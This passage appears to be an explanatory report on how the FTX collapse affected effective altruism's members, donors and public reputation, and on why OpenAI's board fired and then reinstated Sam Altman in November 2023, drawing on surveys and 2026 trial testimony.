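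Recruitment may also have lowered the 6.77 figure. Some respondents came through an email to people who had taken the previous survey. Most of the others came from a post on the movement's forum that also advertised a survey about harassment, and they were less satisfied than the email group. The much larger 2024 member survey put average satisfaction at 7.11, compared with 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The FTX collapse barely shows up in that series. But the 2022 average mixes answers from before and after the bankruptcy, and none of these surveys could include people who had left the movement.

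What members did was more revealing than how satisfied they were:

| Change members reported in the 2023–24 survey | Share |
|---|---|
| Stopped using the name "effective altruism" while still promoting its ideas or projects | 31% |
| Temporarily stopped promoting effective altruism | 15% |
| Stopped taking part in its online spaces | 7% |
| Permanently stopped promoting it | 6% |
| Stopped attending its events | 6% |
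| Stopped working on any of its projects | 4% |
| Stopped donating to its projects | 3% |

Nearly a third had dropped the label but still supported the cause, which fits the earlier finding that few members had doubts about the principles. Counts of self-described effective altruists after the collapse will therefore miss some people who still work on the same problems for the same reasons. In 2024, 53% of members in the main survey answered above the midpoint when asked how comfortable they were telling others about their involvement, but that question has no equivalent from before the collapse.

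The researchers also asked what members were dissatisfied with, and 304 people gave reasons. Thirteen per cent of them cited FTX as a very important reason. Four per cent cited OpenAI, even though the survey opened less than four weeks after the company's board fired Altman. Members complained more often about how the movement chose its causes (22%), its leadership (20%) and its record on diversity and inclusion (19%). Sixteen per cent thought it paid too much attention to AI and other long-term risks, slightly more than cited FTX.

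The FTX figure is probably too low, because some people who complained about leadership may have had FTX in mind. One of the researchers suggested the crisis had weakened members' faith in the leadership and made them more receptive to older criticisms. Trust in Open Philanthropy and CEA had fallen slightly further since 2022. Forty-one per cent agreed that the movement had a leadership vacuum and 22% disagreed, though the same researcher worried that the wording was leading. Forty-six per cent wanted the community to change more in response to FTX than it already had.

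### What people did

CEA and EA Funds, which pools donations and passes them on to projects, published regular figures on how many people read, joined and gave. By September 2023 many of these had turned for the worse:

| Measure | Before the FTX collapse | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly change in newsletter subscribers | +289 (June 2020 to November 2022) | −153 (December 2022 to September 2023) |
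| New Giving What We Can pledges | Baseline: 2022 | About 70% fewer in 2023 |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds, compared with a year earlier | Higher every month from the fund's launch in 2017 | About 10% lower in early 2023, 20% lower by September |
| Rise in EA Funds donors from November to December | 36% on average over the previous five years | 6% in 2022 |
| Logged-in forum users, compared with a year earlier | Up 143% in October 2022 | Unchanged in August 2023 |

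The newsletter is a good example of how much the estimated effect depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the collapse. If the mailing list had kept growing by 289 people a month, it would have gained 2,601 subscribers in the nine months from the start of December 2022 to the start of September 2023. It actually lost 1,377, leaving it 3,978 short of that baseline, or 442 a month. About two-thirds of the shortfall was growth that didn't happen, and the rest was the net loss of subscribers.

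These losses could reflect disillusionment or a shortage of funds. People who cancel a subscription have probably lost interest or trust, but people who never sign up may not have heard of the newsletter, perhaps because local groups had less money for outreach once FTX's donations stopped. The public figures gave only the net change each month, not how many people joined and left, so they don't show how much each contributed.

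Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Pledges fell by about 70%, the steepest drop in the table. The January comparison may be unfair because the organisation seems not to have run its usual pledge drive in 2023, but the drop is about as steep without that month. Pledging money for life takes a lot of trust in the people who recommend charities, so it makes sense that pledges fell further than forum visits.

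Donations to EA Funds also fell. In the first nine months of 2023, they were 23% lower than in the same months of 2022 and 57% lower than in 2021, an unusually good year, but 6% higher than in 2020. A few large gifts can hide a fall in the number of donors. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety researchers, raised $875,000 in September 2023, compared with $1.3 million in the previous eight months.

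Some other evidence is much weaker than it looks. Traffic to the movement's introductory web page fell in 2023 to its lowest level since 2017, but the decline had begun in early 2022, before MacAskill's book briefly reversed it. In 2023, attendance rose at the London conference and fell at the one in the San Francisco area, but both had changed venue. Google searches for the movement were about as common in mid-2023 as in early 2022, but related searches had become more negative. Of the 19 most common, one was clearly negative in the first three months of 2022, compared with eight in the summer of 2023, including "effective altruism cult".

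80,000 Hours, one of the main routes into AI safety, seemed barely affected. One of its founders said in April 2023 that its figures had held up, and the numbers it released later that year showed no large effect from FTX. The movement's worst falls were in pledges and donors, while the part that sent people into AI careers kept going, just as ChatGPT had made those careers look far more relevant.

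### What students and the public knew

Most of the general public had no opinion of effective altruism for the FTX collapse to damage. Between November 2022 and February 2023, interviewers asked American university students what effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. Most had not heard of it, and of the 233 who had, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. The question was a poor test of damaged trust, since a student could describe the movement correctly and think less of it because of FTX without mentioning the scandal. Organisers of university effective altruism groups were not very worried in May 2023, rating their concern about how their campus saw them at 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, both to say that they had seen no effect.

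Polls can overestimate how many people have heard of effective altruism because its name consists of two familiar words. In 2023 the polling company YouGov reported that 22% of 1,000 Americans were familiar with it and that 81% of these approved of it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* (2023) argued that the 22% figure was almost certainly wrong. In the researchers' own poll that October, 16% of Americans claimed to have heard of the movement, but only about 3% appeared to know what it was, and about 1% passed a stricter test. If the same held for YouGov's sample, only 10 to 30 of its 1,000 respondents knew what effective altruism was, and most of those who approved of it did not.

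People taking the test first pick the terms they recognise from a list that includes at least one invented term. In a later poll, 8% claimed to have heard of the invented term "globally neutral advocacy". Anyone who picks effective altruism and claims to understand it must then explain it in their own words. A vague but recognisable explanation passes the "permissive" test. To pass the "stringent" test, people must clearly describe a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or careers, or mention someone linked to the movement. Explanations copied from the internet don't count.

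Awareness of effective altruism is low even among university students. *How many people have heard of effective altruism* estimated it at 7% by the permissive test and 2.8% by the stringent one, with the stringent figure rising to 4.1% at the top 50 universities.

Public awareness of effective altruism did not rise noticeably after FTX collapsed, despite months of news about Bankman-Fried. In an earlier poll of 6,130 Americans, 19% claimed to know the term and 2.6% passed the checks, close to the results of October 2023. In polls from February and March 2023, about 99% of people who knew of effective altruism did not mention FTX, and their attitudes remained positive, perhaps even slightly more so than before. Those who knew about both thought much less of the movement, but there were so few of them that the size of the difference is very uncertain.

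The best later evidence comes from Pulse, a large survey of American attitudes to charity and various causes. Fewer than 1% of the 4,890 adults in its first round, run between July and September 2024, passed the stringent test. *Pulse 2024* reported that 51% of those who passed were positive about effective altruism and 38% were negative. Nine respondents alluded to FTX when they explained the term. All nine were negative, and they made up more than half of the negative answers, so the 38% represents fewer than 18 people.

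Rethink Priorities repeated the survey between February and April 2025 with about 5,600 adults. Awareness of effective altruism was still 1 to 2%. Among people who knew of the movement, 65 to 70% were positive and 20 to 28% negative, depending on which test they had passed. Those who had also heard of FTX rated it lower than those who had not. Among people who passed the stringent test, the ratings were 4.4 and 5.6 respectively.

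The apparent improvement since 2024 means very little. With a sample of only 56 people (1% of 5,600), a result of 65% could easily be 13 points too high or too low, and Rethink Priorities itself found no reliable change. The lower rating among people who knew of FTX also does not prove that FTX lowered it, since people who closely follow finance and technology news may have disliked the movement for other reasons.

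Far more people know about FTX than about effective altruism. In early 2025, 16% of American adults said they had heard of FTX and 20% said they had heard of Bankman-Fried, both slightly lower than six months earlier. At most about one in ten of the people who recognised FTX could also have explained effective altruism. The scandal was doing little damage to the movement's reputation among the general public, because few people knew about both. CEA was preparing for the possibility that this would change, as Netflix planned to release *The Altruists*, a drama series about FTX, in 2026.

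Rethink Priorities also gave a short description of the movement's ideas to people who had not heard of it. Fifty-seven per cent liked the ideas and 7% disliked them. Approval had fallen slightly since 2024, most of all among Republicans. In the latest results, 50% of Republicans were positive, compared with 67% of Democrats.

### The people nobody polled

A representative survey of 5,600 Americans may not include anyone who writes AI policy or trains advanced models. Effective altruists' influence rested on a few hundred specialists, a handful of companies and a very small number of donors, and any of these could have turned against them without noticeably changing a national poll. The pollsters reported no sign of a large backlash among the better-educated and better-informed Americans they questioned, but part of that work was private. In 2023, when a member suggested surveying machine-learning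 researchers and Silicon Valley workers, CEA knew of no plan to do so.

There are second-hand reports but no polls. Fundraisers for the movement's organisations said in mid-2023 that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding movement-building, a few others were giving more to make up for FTX, and most had not changed. They thought fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered. The fundraisers had an interest in sounding confident, but they would also have known if donors were refusing to give.

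CEA staff had heard that people working in government policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. One staff member found this plausible but suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much other people cared about the movement's troubles. No one gave figures to support either view.

### Recovery

CEA reported that the number of people taking part in its programmes shrank moderately in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it grew by 20 to 25% in every tier of participants, from people who are curious about the movement to people with careers built on its ideas. CEA had aimed for 7.5 to 10%.

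| Programme | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People taking a first step, such as reading several pages of the website | 47,000 | 58,000 | About +25% |
| Attendees at EA Global, the main conferences | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| Attendees at smaller regional conferences | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
| Newsletter subscribers who clicked on at least one link | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| Logged-in forum users | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |

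CEA reports 20% growth at regional conferences, but its own attendance figures work out to 13%. It also estimated the growth of the top tier, because a supplier stopped providing the data in November 2025. Despite these problems, the figures show that overall, more people were coming to the movement's events and reading its material.

Higher attendance does not necessarily mean that trust recovered, however. CEA raised the number of its small one-day-style "summits" from three to nine in 2025, which would be expected to bring in more people, while its costs rose only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis. The growth could also have come from newcomers who had never formed a view of the leaders of 2022, while members who lost faith stayed away.

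Forum traffic is an especially poor measure of trust in effective altruism. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), the former head of CEA's online team wrote that drama drives more engagement than anything else and produces the worst discussions. The forum was busiest when FTX collapsed. CEA said its staff had stabilised use of the forum in 2025, after two years of continuous decline, while more than halving the hours they spent on it. The lack of growth may not be a bad thing.

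The newsletter has regained the subscribers it lost. According to *Moving on from the EA Forum*, it grew steadily in 2025 for the first time since 2022, passed a record 60,000 subscribers in the middle of the year, and had close to 64,000 by the end of January 2026. Pledges have also risen, at least among people who attend conferences. CEA (2026) counted the equivalent of 171.5 full pledges at its events in 2025, up from 97.7 the year before, with each trial pledge counted as a tenth of a full one. There is no matching total for all new pledges, so it is unclear how much of the 70% drop this has reversed.

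Zach, CEA's chief executive, thought morale was much better than in 2023 and 2024, though he presented this as anecdotal. He said only that public opinion of the movement seemed to have stabilised, and he doubted that CEA's work had made a measurable difference to it. His account of hiring suggests that the damage persisted. CEA wanted seven people in its communications team by the end of 2025 and had three, partly because some candidates were nervous about representing a movement with a tarnished reputation. One applicant had been reluctant to have effective altruism on her CV.

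CEA set a growth target of 10 to 15% for 2026. This was higher than its 2025 target but lower than the growth it achieved that year, so that staff could improve existing programmes before expanding them. Its list of *Upcoming conferences* includes EA Global in New York on 16–18 October, as well as six regional conferences and eight summits between August and December. That is nearly as many summits as in all of 2025.

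## Why did OpenAI's board fire Sam Altman, and was effective altruism the cause?

Four directors of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Testimony and documents that came out later mostly support the explanation that they no longer believed what he told them. They relied heavily on complaints from two executives who had no known ties to effective altruism. Many onlookers took the dismissal for a coup by effective altruists who were afraid of AI. Two of the four directors did have ties to the movement, and their votes were its clearest contribution.

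### Six directors and a duty to the mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, but the charity's board kept control of the company and could dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than humans at many tasks, benefits all of humanity. When it announced Altman's firing, OpenAI (2023) said the board's fundamental responsibility was to advance this mission.

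Elon Musk, a co-founder who provided most of OpenAI's early money, later sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its mission. The trial, held in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, produced most of the sworn evidence about the firing. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that one of Musk's witnesses, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, testified about the duties of a charity's directors. A charity has no owners. Its directors must be careful, loyal and faithful to its mission, and one of their most important jobs is to choose and assess the chief executive. They can appropriately dismiss him if they decide he is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers had paid Schizer at least $300,000, which is a reason to be cautious about his criticisms of OpenAI, but these general points are conventional. The OpenAI directors' first duty was to the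 mission rather than to Microsoft or other investors.

Six people sat on the board at the start of November 2023:

| Director | Position | Known ties to effective altruism | Role in the firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None | Lost his job and his seat |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | None | Lost his seat, then resigned from the company |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | None | Voted to dismiss Altman |
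| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | None | Voted to dismiss Altman |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Served as a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity | Voted to dismiss Altman |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at CSET | Worked at Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET | Voted to dismiss Altman |

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the independent directors, who did not work for OpenAI and held no shares in it.

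OpenAI's board shrank from nine members to six in 2023, when the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, the former Republican congressman Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis, who had worked at several of Musk's companies, left and nobody replaced them. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, reported that Zilis stepped down after Musk launched a competitor, xAI. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director without warning, which required five votes on a board of nine but only four on a board of six. Altman's critics had exactly four votes, so they could not have removed him if any one of them had disagreed.

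In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his pretrial questioning under oath, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He would not call it planning, because it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Board departures in 2023, which had several unrelated causes, made it possible.

### How the four directors decided

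Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever confided his concerns, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Sutskever then talked to all three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether Sutskever had screenshots to support his claims.

Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. He believed the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he worried about leaks and thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away if he learned of them. Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

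Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever told the jury that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". One incident in the memo concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models. Murati gave a similar account in her deposition. Futurism reported her saying that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to bypass the safety board.

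In October 2023 Toner published a research paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Within weeks, he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

Removing Toner would not by itself have saved Altman, because his three remaining opponents would still have been a majority of the five directors. Replacing her with an ally of his would have saved him by splitting the board three to three. The majority against Altman was fragile, which may be part of why the directors acted so quickly.

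On a video call on 17 November, the board told Altman he was fired, minutes before announcing it publicly. In its statement, the board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its ability to do its job, but it gave no examples. It named Murati interim chief executive and praised her at some length, without mentioning that she was the source of much of the evidence against him.

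The statement also described "a deliberative review process", but Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. He had not checked Murati's accounts with the other people involved, and he could not recall the directors discussing whether they should. For example, he wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but when OpenAI's lawyer asked if he had learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said no.

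### Why the directors stopped trusting Altman

The best-supported explanation is the one the directors gave on the first day. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. In a video deposition played to the jury, McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behaviour. She also said that OpenAI had designed its structure to resist pressure from investors, but that this worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. The independent directors did not work at OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley rarely spoke to Sutskever outside meetings. If the independent directors could not rely on the chief executive, they had few other ways of finding out what was happening.

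Toner had given examples in a May 2024 podcast interview. Fortune (2024) reported her claim that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said he always had an innocuous-sounding explanation when they raised concerns, which was why they took so long to act.

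Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, so other people's evidence is a useful check on theirs. Zilis, who had left the board before the firing and considered Altman a friend, also testified that several incidents had made her worry about his candour. Her example was a proposed deal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. This is weak evidence of dishonesty, because both men had disclosed their interests and did not vote on the deal, and Zilis mostly thought it was a strange bet on unproven technology. She may also have been biased, because she has four children with Musk, who was suing Altman.

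Sutskever is a more valuable witness. When he gave his deposition, he still owned a stake in OpenAI that had risen in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had also signed the letter calling for Altman's return, which he said he did to keep the company from being destroyed. Despite these reasons to play down his accusations, he confirmed that the memo had expressed his view at the time. However, he and Murati each now run a competing AI company.

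The law firm WilmerHale conducted the only formal investigation. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two members of the new board, chose the firm, according to OpenAI (2023). Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that "a breakdown in trust" had led to the firing, and that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. They found that the directors had expected the decision to ease OpenAI's internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

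These findings carry some weight because the new directors had little reason to flatter the people they replaced. Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to OODAloop (2024). But OpenAI never published a full report, and the summary doesn't settle whether Altman lied. WilmerHale found that the board was entitled to fire him and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Both findings could be true if Altman was honest and the directors were suspicious of him, or if he was dishonest but they could have chosen to keep him.

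In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on memos that Sutskever and Dario Amodei had compiled while they worked at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted their description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The investigation showed that complaints about Altman's honesty extended beyond the directors and beyond a single quarrel. But Sutskever had taken most of his material from Murati, so their complaints were not independent, and Amodei was running OpenAI's main competitor when the investigation came out.

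Altman rejects all of this. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it. He also denied creating a "toxic culture of lying", a charge that *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) traced to a former director's recorded testimony. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court. OpenAI's lawyers focused on how the directors had handled the firing, and questioned Sutskever about hearsay, unchecked claims, and how often Toner and McCauley attended meetings in person.

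The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict does not settle whether Altman was honest, because the case was about whether he and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. The fairest conclusion is that the directors had sincerely lost trust in Altman, for reasons several senior colleagues shared, but did not check the evidence well enough before acting on it.

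### Rivalries among executives

Sutskever's memo also described many disputes over who would run what. In one section he accused Altman of undermining him and Murati, and of pitting him against Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's director of research. Asked what the lying consisted of, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Press reports in November 2023 said Altman had reduced Sutskever's role the month before. Another section concerned Amodei's time at OpenAI, when he had wanted to run all research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands.

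Murati had her own grievances, including what the memo called "subtle retaliation" for feedback she had given Altman, and she became interim chief executive when he was fired. People understandably thought the executives had used the board to settle a fight.

This explains much about the timing and the evidence, but not the votes of D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, who had no jobs at OpenAI to protect or win. It also fits poorly with later events, since Murati was soon trying to bring Altman back and Sutskever changed sides within days. People trying to take over a company would presumably have considered whether its employees would accept them, but Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way".

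Office politics and dishonesty are hard to separate here. An executive who hears that his boss has promised the same authority to someone else may call it lying, while the boss may think of it as managing two ambitious people. The memo contained many such incidents, and the independent directors had to judge them from screenshots. They could have judged more reliably what Altman had told, or failed to tell, the board itself, such as the ChatGPT release. Most of Toner's public examples concern these dealings with the board.

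### Did effective altruism cause the firing?

The best evidence for blaming effective altruism comes from the days after the firing. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying, even more directly than this, that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

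Sutskever also testified that on the weekend of 18 November, Anthropic proposed merging with OpenAI and taking over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or the reverse. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

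OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Sutskever about Toner's links to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband. Eddy was implying a conflict of interest. Toner's paper gives that suspicion some basis, since she clearly thought better of Anthropic than most OpenAI directors would have.

But the merger talks came after the vote. If the directors had fired Altman to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, they would probably have discussed the plan beforehand with Anthropic and with Sutskever, whose vote they needed and who hated the idea. Instead, they appointed Murati and announced a search for a permanent chief executive. The merger proposal looks like an improvised response to the threat of OpenAI's collapse. Sutskever's account is also one man's recollection nearly two years later, and he was vague about much of it.

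Toner's remark about the mission is less extreme than it sounds, because it follows from the duty Schizer described. A charity exists for its purpose, and its directors may have to accept the loss of a valuable subsidiary if keeping it would defeat that purpose. OpenAI had set itself up this way before Toner joined the board. Still, a director who had spent years thinking about AI catastrophe would find it easier to say this to alarmed executives. Her background probably influenced her conduct after the firing more than the decision to fire Altman.

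WilmerHale found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that finding, since customers and investors wanted to hear that its products were safe. But Emmett Shear, who briefly succeeded Murati as chief executive under the old board, also denied that a disagreement over safety had caused the firing, and he had no need to protect Altman.

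Safety did play an indirect part in the firing. Altman's alleged falsehoods included some about safety reviews, and McCauley testified that the board was having doubts about its oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". The directors worried that Altman might not tell them if a model were dangerous, though they did not claim that any particular model was. Anyone who took OpenAI's mission seriously could have had this worry, and Sutskever and D'Angelo, who did not belong to the effective altruism movement, voted the same way as Toner and McCauley.

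Effective altruism did affect who was on the board. If Altman's allies had held Toner's and McCauley's seats, he would have kept his job. Toner might well not have been on the board without Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, which gave Karnofsky the seat she seems to have inherited. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy or any other effective altruist organisation knew about the plan to fire Altman or asked for it. Effective altruists had helped to put independent-minded people on the board, roughly as they had hoped, and two of them voted to fire Altman after senior staff told them he was lying.

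### What people got wrong in the first week

On 22 November 2023, reports suggested that Altman's dismissal might be linked to Q*, a secret OpenAI project that could solve school-level maths problems. Staff had supposedly warned the board about the safety implications shortly before it acted. The directors never mentioned such a warning in their later explanations, and WilmerHale ruled out safety concerns as the reason. Toner and McCauley talked about honesty and oversight instead, although they would have benefited from saying they had protected the public from a dangerous machine. Sutskever also testified that he had wanted Altman gone for a year, so a last-minute discovery isn't needed to explain the firing.

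McCauley testified that she heard reports at the time that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". The directors had acted in secret and given Altman no chance to respond, but they had the authority to dismiss him, and WilmerHale agreed that doing so was within their discretion.

Later accounts also needed correcting. *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey wrote in 2025 that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer the firing. He denied this under oath. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, describes directors who came to distrust Altman but could not persuade OpenAI's executives and employees to replace him. That description has held up well.

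In the first week, almost nobody outside the boardroom knew that Murati's screenshots filled the memo that had persuaded the directors, or that she and Sutskever had been talking about Altman's removal long before it happened. She appeared to be a capable deputy whom the board had promoted at short notice and who then sided with the staff. Because the directors never named their sources, employees had to choose between a popular chief executive and a one-line accusation from four people, two of whom most employees had probably never met.

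## Why was the firing reversed, and what control over OpenAI did altruists lose?

OpenAI's directors took Altman back because almost all of the company's staff threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered to hire them. No investor or employee had the legal power to overrule the directors. Toner and McCauley gave up their seats in the settlement, and for almost three years afterwards OpenAI's board had no member with known ties to effective altruism.

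### Five days in November

The directors were in a strong legal position. The charity had no shareholders who could vote them out. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the charity's commercial subsidiary but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the firing about a minute before the public did.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described its contracts with OpenAI at the Musk trial (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). In deals made in 2019, 2021 and 2023, Microsoft supplied money, cloud computing and custom-built supercomputers. In return it got a share of the profits and an exclusive licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could still sell its own products. Microsoft could also place 20 employees inside OpenAI. Nadella said he had wanted to protect the investment and fight for it.

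On Friday 17 November the board fired Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned from the company within hours, followed by three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. The directors gave staff no example of Altman's alleged lack of candour. An internal memo said that the firing was not over "malfeasance", which ruled out the kind of reason most likely to satisfy people. The directors may have kept quiet to protect Murati, their main source. They could legally fire Altman without giving reasons, but they needed OpenAI's staff of about 770 to keep working there.

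On Saturday, investors including Microsoft and Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. Thrive, a venture capital firm, was leading a purchase of existing OpenAI shares that valued the company at $86 billion and would let employees turn their shares into cash. The firing put the purchase in doubt, and some investors considered writing down their stakes to zero.

The share sale exposed a weakness in a structure meant to resist pressure from investors. The directors could ignore an investor who wanted Altman back more easily than they could ignore employees who stood to lose a lot of money if that investor withdrew. Loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares both gave employees a reason to want him back, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed to their anger.

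The directors reportedly agreed in principle on Saturday to resign and let Altman return, then missed the deadline to do so. On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati and two other executives, Jason Kwon and Brad Lightcap, pushed for a new board, and Murati planned to rehire Altman. Fortune (2026) described a text exchange from that period in which Altman asked her whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

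The board replaced her on Sunday with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. At least two other people had reportedly turned down executive jobs, and the merger talks with Anthropic had failed. The board could appoint a chief executive but could not make the staff work for him, and dozens of employees announced their resignations. Even Shear did not defend the firing, and said he would investigate why the board had done it.

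On Monday 20 November Microsoft said it was hiring Altman, Brockman and several of the researchers who had resigned, and it offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. The offer was credible because Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so researchers could expect to continue much of the same work. Microsoft's share price had fallen by nearly 3% after the firing, but it reached a record high after the company announced it was hiring Altman. Shareholders apparently thought Microsoft would do well whether or not OpenAI survived, which gave it a strong negotiating position.

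The same day, employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Eventually 745 of the 770 employees (97%) signed it. The count probably overstates how strongly they felt. Signing was easy, especially once most colleagues had signed, and nobody had to carry out the threat. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. But the directors could not test how many were bluffing without risking the company, and more than 100 of OpenAI's customers had reportedly contacted Anthropic.

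Sutskever signed the letter too, but the other three directors who had voted for the firing had not publicly changed their minds. They were still a majority of the board, so they could have refused to give in. Toner had said that letting the company fail could be consistent with its mission, but in this case it probably wouldn't have been. Most of the staff would have gone to Microsoft, which would have carried on developing the same technology under Altman, with no charity in charge of it.

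### What the directors got in return

The two sides reached a deal late on 21 November, and Altman was chief executive again by the 22nd. Sutskever voted to bring him back, hoping to save the company, and testified in court that the reversal was "a Hail Mary".

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. The new board was provisional, and its job included finding more directors. Microsoft gained an observer, who could attend board meetings but not vote.

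The old directors used their legal power to win some concessions. Altman had wanted everyone who voted against him to resign, but he had to accept D'Angelo staying on the board. He and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman agreed to the investigation that WilmerHale carried out. When the investigation ended in March 2024, less than four months after he lost his seat, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

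Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of very capable AI and how to reduce them. She testified that she had worried the new directors didn't have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, according to The Mendocino Voice.

### The safety staff leave

Sutskever and Jan Leike, two of OpenAI's most senior safety researchers, left in May 2024. Both had been prominent in the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever told the jury the team had been doing "the most important work for the long term". Fortune (2024) reported that Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting its safety culture in favour of "shiny products", and said he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time".

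OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team soon after Sutskever left. Campbell said managers told her at the end of 2024 that her team would be disbanded too. They offered its members the chance to find other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left.

The failed firing probably led to Sutskever's departure, since he had accused his boss of lying and lost. It is less clear that the firing caused the other departures. Leike's complaint was about priorities, and Campbell said that OpenAI had been moving from research towards commercial products throughout her years there. That shift would likely have continued under almost any chief executive who had to pay for the computing power. There is no count of how many of those who left had ties to effective altruism. But the altruists had hoped since 2017 that safety researchers could work inside a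 leading laboratory, and OpenAI was becoming a worse place for that.

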